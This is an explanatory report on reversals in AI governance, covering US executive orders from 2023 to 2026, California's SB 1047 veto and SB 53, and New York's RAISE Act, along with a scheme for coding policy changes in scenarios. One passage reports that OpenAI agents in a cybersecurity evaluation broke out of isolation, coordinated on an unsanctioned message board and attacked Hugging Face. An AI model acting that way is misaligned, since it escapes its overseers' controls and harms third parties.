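# Policy reversals and partisan swings in AI governance, and how to represent them in scenarios of the future

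## What a scenario writer needs to know about changing AI rules

AI governance is the set of laws, executive orders, agency rules, company pledges and international declarations through which governments and firms try to steer how people develop and use AI. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, and governments have already withdrawn or redirected a good part of it. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. California's governor vetoed a major safety bill in 2024, and a series of international summits that began with a focus on safety turned toward economic opportunity. A governance reversal is any change that withdraws, blocks, undoes or redirects an AI rule, institution or commitment. Scenario writers need a way to represent these reversals, because a scenario in which rules only tighten, or only loosen, leaves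 out much of what has happened so far.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Scenario planning is a family of methods for testing a plan against several plausible futures rather than a single predicted one. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes the approach for AI, describes the usual procedure in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The planner picks some uncertain features of the world, called parameters, and gives each a small number of possible values. Each combination of values, usually with a story attached, is a scenario. Two parameters with two extreme values each give the familiar two-by-two grid of four futures, but the number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Hua and Belfield, in a study of European competition law, chose parameters that allow 486 combinations, and Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters whose values combine in 15,116,544 ways.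 That is too many to test a plan against, so Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computational method to pick out four clusters.

A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event by a defined date, and someone can score it afterwards. Scenarios often carry no probability. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions that lead to it. Convergence Analysis treats the two methods as complementary. A plan will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and the planner then needs to know which ones are more likely. For example, a government testing institute could use a forecast to judge whether a given executive order will still be in force in February 2029, and a scenario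 to work out what to do if it is not.

AI scenarios include governance among their parameters because their readers are often officials, who can change the rules. CFG began with 25 parameters, chosen for their bearing on high-stakes decisions, and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. One of the nine is a multilateral safety agreement, which CFG defines as a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, that restricts the development of models above some threshold. CFG coded each parameter 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG then discarded the implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Kilian and colleagues also include a governance parameter, "the international governance bodies in place when advanced AI is developed".

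Both definitions describe governance at a single moment, as absent or present, weak or strong. That is enough for some purposes, but it can't represent an agreement that countries sign in 2028 and abandon in 2030. CFG, for example, judged the next administration's policies highly influential but left the 2024 US presidential election out of the nine, reasoning that it was "upstream" and acted through other things, such as export controls. CFG wrote its stories year by year, so a reversal could appear in the narrative, but the underlying grid doesn't require one.

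### A running example

"Governance strength" is too vague to track through a history, let alone assign a probability to. A scenario writer can more usefully track whether the government requires US developers to submit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for government testing before release (mandatory), asks them to do so (voluntary), or does neither (none).

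Going by the legal text, the United States is in the voluntary state at the end of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2 (Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3, agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

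Mandatory reviews are still a real possibility. The Miami Herald reported that the administration considered them before dropping the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, all of which would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

Some borderline cases need to be decided before coding starts. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for independent audits, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as part of a self-regulatory framework. An audit by a private firm that the developer hires is not government testing, so the accord does not by itself change the example's state. Two of the three bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would also leave the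 testing to independent organizations, but the results would go to a regulator with the power to stop a release, so both bills belong under mandatory. A coder should also note whether a rule covers release to a few trusted partners or release to the public, since the 30 days in the June order are counted from the release to trusted partners.

### Strictness, direction, volatility and ease of undoing

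Writers on AI policy often confuse four properties of governance. Strictness is how much the rules require at a given time. Direction is whether they are getting stricter or looser. Volatility is how often and how far governance changes direction. The ease of undoing a rule depends on how many people must agree to end it and how fast they can act.

The differences between three invented six-year histories are easier to see if each year's rules are scored 0 for "none", 1 for "voluntary" and 2 for "mandatory". Total movement is the sum of the yearly changes, ignoring their sign. A turn is a point where a rise is followed by a fall, or a fall by a rise.

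| History | Yearly values | Average strictness | Total movement | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Swing | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

All three have the same average, although the average is a rough measure because the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The climb and the swing also end at the same level, so a grid that sorts futures by their final condition would group them together. But they would affect a developer quite differently. In the climb, it makes sense to hire a testing staff in the third year and keep it. In the swing, that staff would have no federal work every other year, and a firm that expects the pattern may decide to invest as little as possible in each mandatory year and wait for it to end.

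The numbers don't show how easily a policy can be undone. The steady history could come from a policy made by an act of Congress or by one president's signature alone, and the two would look identical until somebody tried to end them.

### Instruments and who can undo them

How easily a rule can be undone depends largely on its legal or political form. To repeal a statute, Congress must pass another one, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Courts can also strike a statute down. Passing a statute in the first place is slow for similar reasons. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three pending bills, had only one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A writer who has Congress respond to a crisis with a binding testing regime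 should allow for these delays.

A president can revoke his own or a predecessor's executive order by signing another. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the 2023 order was revoked this way on January 20, 2025, the day the new administration took office. Section 5 of the June 2026 order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a company that relied on it would have no claim under it if a later president revoked it. An order can also become less effective without being revoked, for instance if it lacks funding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the June order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the cybersecurity clearinghouse the order directs it to form.

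Executive orders also have legal limits. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory preclearance by order without existing statutory authority or a new law, and courts would quickly stop an attempt. If that is right, a scenario in which the running example changes from voluntary to mandatory and stays that way needs more than an executive order.

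Agencies can withdraw their own guidance, often with little more than a notice. They can also rescind formal regulations, though usually through a longer procedure that courts may review. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A year later, the administration that had rescinded the rule wanted to restrict a model but no longer had that category to use.

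A voluntary accord can end without a repeal, because any signatory can withdraw and the government can stop asking companies to comply. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism to enforce it. The companies have since set deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet both dates without a completed audit.

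Summit declarations are weaker still. They are promises between governments, usually without legal force at home. A government that has changed its mind can decline to sign the next one, and the next host can choose another agenda.

### When text and practice differ

The text behind the running example has not changed since June 2, 2026, but practice changed within days. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but by other accounts it took the model away from the public altogether. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

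The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a sharp critic of the administration, recounts this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the program is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published much the same judgment in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which makes the conclusion harder to dismiss as partisan. By December, Hashim and colleagues take the conclusion for granted, writing that the MONITOR bill's licensing regime would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

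Some evidence weighs against the case for de facto licensing. OpenAI had said by June 5 that it would comply with the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). That was a week before the export controls, so fear of being treated like Anthropic cannot explain the promise, though it may well explain why OpenAI accepted a delayed launch three weeks later. The case also rests on the experience of two companies over about a month. In July, the Congressional Research Service still saw a risk that major developers would decline to take part.

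Secrecy makes the text of a rule hard to code. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) It is sensible to keep two entries for each period, one for the text and one for the practice. For the second half of 2026, these would be "voluntary" and "close to mandatory." The difference matters for reversals because a practice that rests on pressure can end without any public act. A new administration can also use the practice for a different purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point becomes a political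 tool for whichever administration inherits it.

### Coding the record

Archives of AI policy already store part of what a scenario writer needs. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, gives the June order's dates, issuing body, status and a summary. To study reversals, a writer also needs to record which way each change went, why it happened and what survived it. The scheme therefore has five fields: date, instrument, direction, cause, and what survived. The cause field takes one of four values (change of party, change within the governing party, shock, economic competition), or two if one is not enough, with the main one first.

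| Date | Instrument | Direction | Cause | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Executive order revoking the 2023 order | Looser | Change of party | Voluntary testing before release |
| May 2025 | Agency rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Change of party; economic competition | The wider export-control regulations |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Stricter | Shock | The refusal of mandatory licensing |
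| June 12, 2026 | Agency applies export controls to two models | Stricter | Shock | The voluntary text of the June 2 order |

Several of these entries involve judgment. The "shock" listed for June 2026 is Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had breakthrough hacking abilities, which the Center for American Progress identifies as the trigger for the order. The direction field sometimes needs a note, because a single scale from loose to strict can't show a change of subject. For example, the Congressional Research Service sees a shift between the 2023 and 2026 orders from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

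A policy's legal strength shows how hard it is to undo, but not necessarily how long the practice around it will last. The James Madison Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for government testing since 2024, and that other leading developers joined them in 2026. These arrangements outlasted the 2023 order, although they had far less legal force.

Once the fields are settled, the writer codes what governments did and checks an existing scenario set for assumptions that rules move only one way. The writer then estimates how long each kind of rule lasts and what remains after it ends. After these steps, the writer has enough information to build reversals into timelines, end states and quantitative models. Finally, the writer tests the resulting expectations against what forecasters believed before past reversals.

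## US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026

On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, let outside experts test their systems before release. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration announced the same day that it was developing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The order followed in October, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.

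### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, but section 4.2 required companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" to make ongoing reports to the Commerce Department. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

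Until Commerce set its own technical threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The general threshold was about five times outside researchers' estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies training such models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

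Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the 2023 order's rules for frontier developers as testing and reporting requirements, a common summary that slightly overstates them. Section 4.2 made companies disclose the results of their safety tests, but it did not make them give the government access to a model, and it gave no official the power to delay a release. The 2023 order therefore belongs under "none" in the running example, even though it put a general legal duty on frontier developers and neither the June order nor the September accord of 2026 imposes a comparable one. The United States moved to "voluntary" only in August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that Commerce set up after the order, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their new models before release.

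Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from firms. (A separate part of section 4.2 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies.) Critics objected that Congress had written the 1950 act for shortages and mobilization, and that Biden had stretched the law to cover ongoing supervision of a commercial technology. No court settled the question before the order ended.

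In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation that would have turned the duty into a quarterly reporting requirement, but it had not made the regulation final by the following January. If it had, the next president could not have ended the duty with a signature alone.

### The revocation and the replacement order

The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 platform. It argued that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" and pledged to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. The platform contained nothing specific on testing frontier models, and very little about what a Republican president would replace the order with.

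President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded dozens of his predecessor's orders and memoranda. The reporting duty ended that day. But revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have done under it, such as issuing guidance and signing agreements.

Three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the actions that agencies had already taken under the revoked order. Section 5 required the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all of these actions and identify any that conflicted with or hindered the new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to. Where that would take time, they had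 to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The order also gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, but it placed no duties on developers.

Under this procedure, an action stayed in place if the reviewers saw no conflict with the new policy. The 2024 testing agreements were among those that stayed, so the running example remained "voluntary" through the best-known reversal in American AI policy, from one party's executive order to the other's.

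### An order dropped in May and signed in June

The administration itself changed direction sixteen months later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the model with breakthrough hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. On May 5, according to the consultancy EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements giving it access to several leading developers' frontier models before release. The center is the renamed Biden-era testing institute.

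Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, 2026, but the White House abruptly called off the ceremony after inviting leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. His change of mind reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The concern was that the policy could weaken America's technological edge (PBS, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks after the cancellation.

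Reporters disagree about how much the order changed between the May draft and the signed version. Mitchell calls the draft "broader", while Lennett calls it nearly identical to the order that Trump signed. The most useful comparison, the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), finds two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. If BGR is right, both descriptions are defensible, because the policy kept its structure but industry won a large cut in the access period, which would have burdened it most.

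The signed text is also narrower than the attention it received suggests. Section 2 covers the defense of government networks and critical infrastructure, and section 4 covers the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 concerns the release of models, and its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would have met the 2023 definition, but would not be a "covered frontier model" under the 2026 order. Trump did not present the order as a change of mind, since the purpose section in the Federal Register credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor placed on developers.

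### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary testing framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The agencies therefore seem to have met their deadline or missed it by a few days, but outsiders still could not read the framework in September.

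Meanwhile the incidents had become more serious. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

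On September 29 Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as sufficient.

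The accord resembles the commitments of July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both, both provide for outside testing or auditing, and the White House suggested each time that law might follow. The main difference is the order of events. Biden took the pledges first and imposed a legal duty three months later, whereas Trump first issued an order that imposed no legal duty and then added the pledges.

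On the same day, Trump signed another executive order, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal usage, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order changes no rules for developers, but anyone who builds a policy record by searching federal documents for "artificial intelligence" may find a false drop in activity after September 2026.

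### How strong is the evidence that incidents caused the turn?

No official text establishes whether Mythos prompted the June order, which mentions no model or incident and refers only to "new national security considerations". The case that it did rests on commentary, timing and content. Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary, names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst, and the Center for American Progress, which has very different politics from the administration's, also points to Mythos. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), from a Substack newsletter, gives the same explanation. None of these accounts is first-hand, and commentators who read one another can agree without having independent evidence.

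The order's timing and content are better evidence that Mythos influenced it. A draft existed within weeks of the April announcement, after the administration had issued nothing similar for more than a year. The order's benchmark tests for the ability that made Mythos alarming. The export controls of June 12 came too late to have contributed to the order, but they show that officials were thinking about Mythos.

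However, Mythos had already been public knowledge for weeks when Trump refused to sign the order on May 21. Between then and the day he signed it, the text and the balance of opinion among the people advising him seem to have changed. Mythos probably explains why an order reached the president, and a dispute within his coalition probably determined when he signed it and how demanding it was.

The July break-in cannot have caused the June order, but it could have caused the September accord. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, though his article quotes no official who makes that link. The accord's terms are consistent with his explanation, since auditors and board oversight are remedies for companies that fail to control their own systems, as OpenAI had. The New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings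 cannot have prompted the meeting, because it appeared on the day of the signing.

A coder should therefore enter "shock" for both steps, note that the cause is inferred, and treat the entry for the accord as less certain.

### Oversight, or self-regulation under a new name?

Some lawyers who advise AI companies quickly described the June order as a return to oversight. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step toward oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but emphasizes the institutions it builds, especially the classified benchmarks and the review window. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, which goes too far, since the Commerce Department had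 announced its testing agreements four weeks earlier. Law firms also have a commercial reason to tell clients that a new order is important. But Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same order as maintaining a permissive regulatory environment.

In a post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the September event the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By Basu's summary, the accord's terms are that the companies should press ahead, project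 optimism and police themselves.

These readings mostly describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for oversight is strongest for models about to be released, where it rests on the June export controls and OpenAI's delayed launch. The White House's denial is hard to reconcile with those events. The evidence for self-regulation is strongest for what happens inside the companies: how they contain their agents, who audits them, and what their boards know. The July break-in happened during an internal evaluation, which a review of finished models before release would not have covered, and the federal government's response to that kind of risk in 2026 was a page of promises.

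Federal oversight did return, but it was narrow and differed from the 2023 arrangement. Under Biden's order, the government could demand information from every developer above a published threshold, but could only request access to the models. In 2026 it has no general legal claim to the information, but it has shown that it can delay a release, under criteria it has not published. If a developer declined to submit a covered model, released it anyway and suffered no consequences, the self-regulation reading would be right about releases too. No such case has become public.

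The administration has not settled the question either. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. Ruberry also reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities, which makes the report due around February 1, 2027 if the count runs from the announcement. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the group's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

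### The sequence coded

The table lists each step in the running example, with separate entries for the legal text and practice. The 2023 and 2024 steps established the policy that later steps reversed, so the table gives no cause of reversal for them.

| Date | Step | Direction | Cause | Text | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Voluntary company commitments | Starting point | n/a | None | None |
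| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Stricter | n/a | None (but mandatory reporting) | None |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with two developers | Stricter | n/a | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | Looser | Change of party | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Looser | Change of party | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| May 5, 2026 | Testing agreements with more developers | Stricter | Shock (inferred from timing) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
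| May 21, 2026 | Draft order dropped | Looser | Economic competition; change within the governing party | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Stricter | Shock (inferred) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| June 12, 2026 | Export controls on two models | Stricter | Shock | Voluntary | Close to mandatory |
| August 3, 2026 | Testing framework confirmed as final | Unknown | n/a | Voluntary (unpublished) | Close to mandatory |
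| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Stricter (disputed) | Shock (weakly inferred) | Voluntary | Close to mandatory |

The direction column contains four turns in federal AI policy, in January 2025 and on May 5, May 21 and June 2, 2026. Only the first coincided with a change of party in the presidency, so the common description of American AI policy as a pendulum, with Democrats tightening the rules and Republicans loosening them, doesn't fully explain the changes. The May draft could reasonably be excluded because it never took effect, but that would still leave two turns, one of them under a single president.

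The two columns for the running example fit the pendulum pattern even less well. Neither moved when the party in power changed. The only change since August 2024 came in June 2026, when a Republican administration made practice stricter.

The idea that policy swings with the party in power fits one part of the record. A Democratic president imposed a legal duty to report, and his Republican successor revoked it on his first day, as his party had promised. No Republican has brought it back. But one reversal does not show that the next Democratic president will restore the duty, which was only one part of federal policy. A scenario written in early 2025 that assumed US policy could change course only at the January 2029 inauguration would have been wrong within seventeen months.

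## California's veto, its later law and the fight over state rules

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both houses throughout, so a change of party can't explain the reversal.

### What SB 1047 would have required

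State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and more than $100 million of computing. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and have a written safety protocol that included tests. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

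Private auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved the detailed regulations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

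The bill was strict, but it would not have changed the running example, because developers and their auditors would have done the testing and no official would have received a model before release.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that society tends to wait for a technology to do harm before acting. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled innovation and threatened California's place as the industry's global hub.

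The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house, or 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators. The Senate vote was large enough, but the Assembly vote was six short.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI's capabilities. But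 he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's objection to the threshold is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 also provided for regulators to update the threshold each year, whereas under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The burden on developers therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than the choice of threshold. In his veto message, he pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, which gives this reading some support.

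### How the bill came back

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but said supporters would keep working on legislation. Newsom announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led a working group of these experts. Its final report in June 2025 covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. In July, Wiener used the findings to rebuild his proposal by amending SB 53, a bill he already had before the legislature, according to MultiState's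 *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Legislators then narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. CalChamber, which had thanked Newsom for the 2024 veto, said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

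According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8. This was almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What the veto removed and what it delayed

The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Effect of the veto |
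|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol with tests; redacted version published | Published framework describing the developer's own approach | Delayed and weakened |
| Release of a risky model | Barred if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments | Ban removed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | None | Removed |
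| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Delayed and weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Delayed and narrowed |
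| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | Up to $1 million per violation | Delayed and mostly reduced |
| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None | Removed |
| Checks on large cloud customers | Required | None | Removed |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Required if funded | Required if funded | Delayed |

California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the delay was about a year. The veto mostly delayed the disclosure duties, but it removed most of the duties that would have limited what a developer could do. The shutdown requirement disappeared in stages. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that in July 2025, SB 53 would still have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the enacted law leaves this out.

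SB 53 does more than require disclosure, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. The developer can rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted a similar law without a veto. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones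 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the state kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

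### The federal attempts to override state law

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in their main tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Republicans controlled the Senate, so this defeat, like the veto in California, came from within the governing party. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November.

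President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not void any state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

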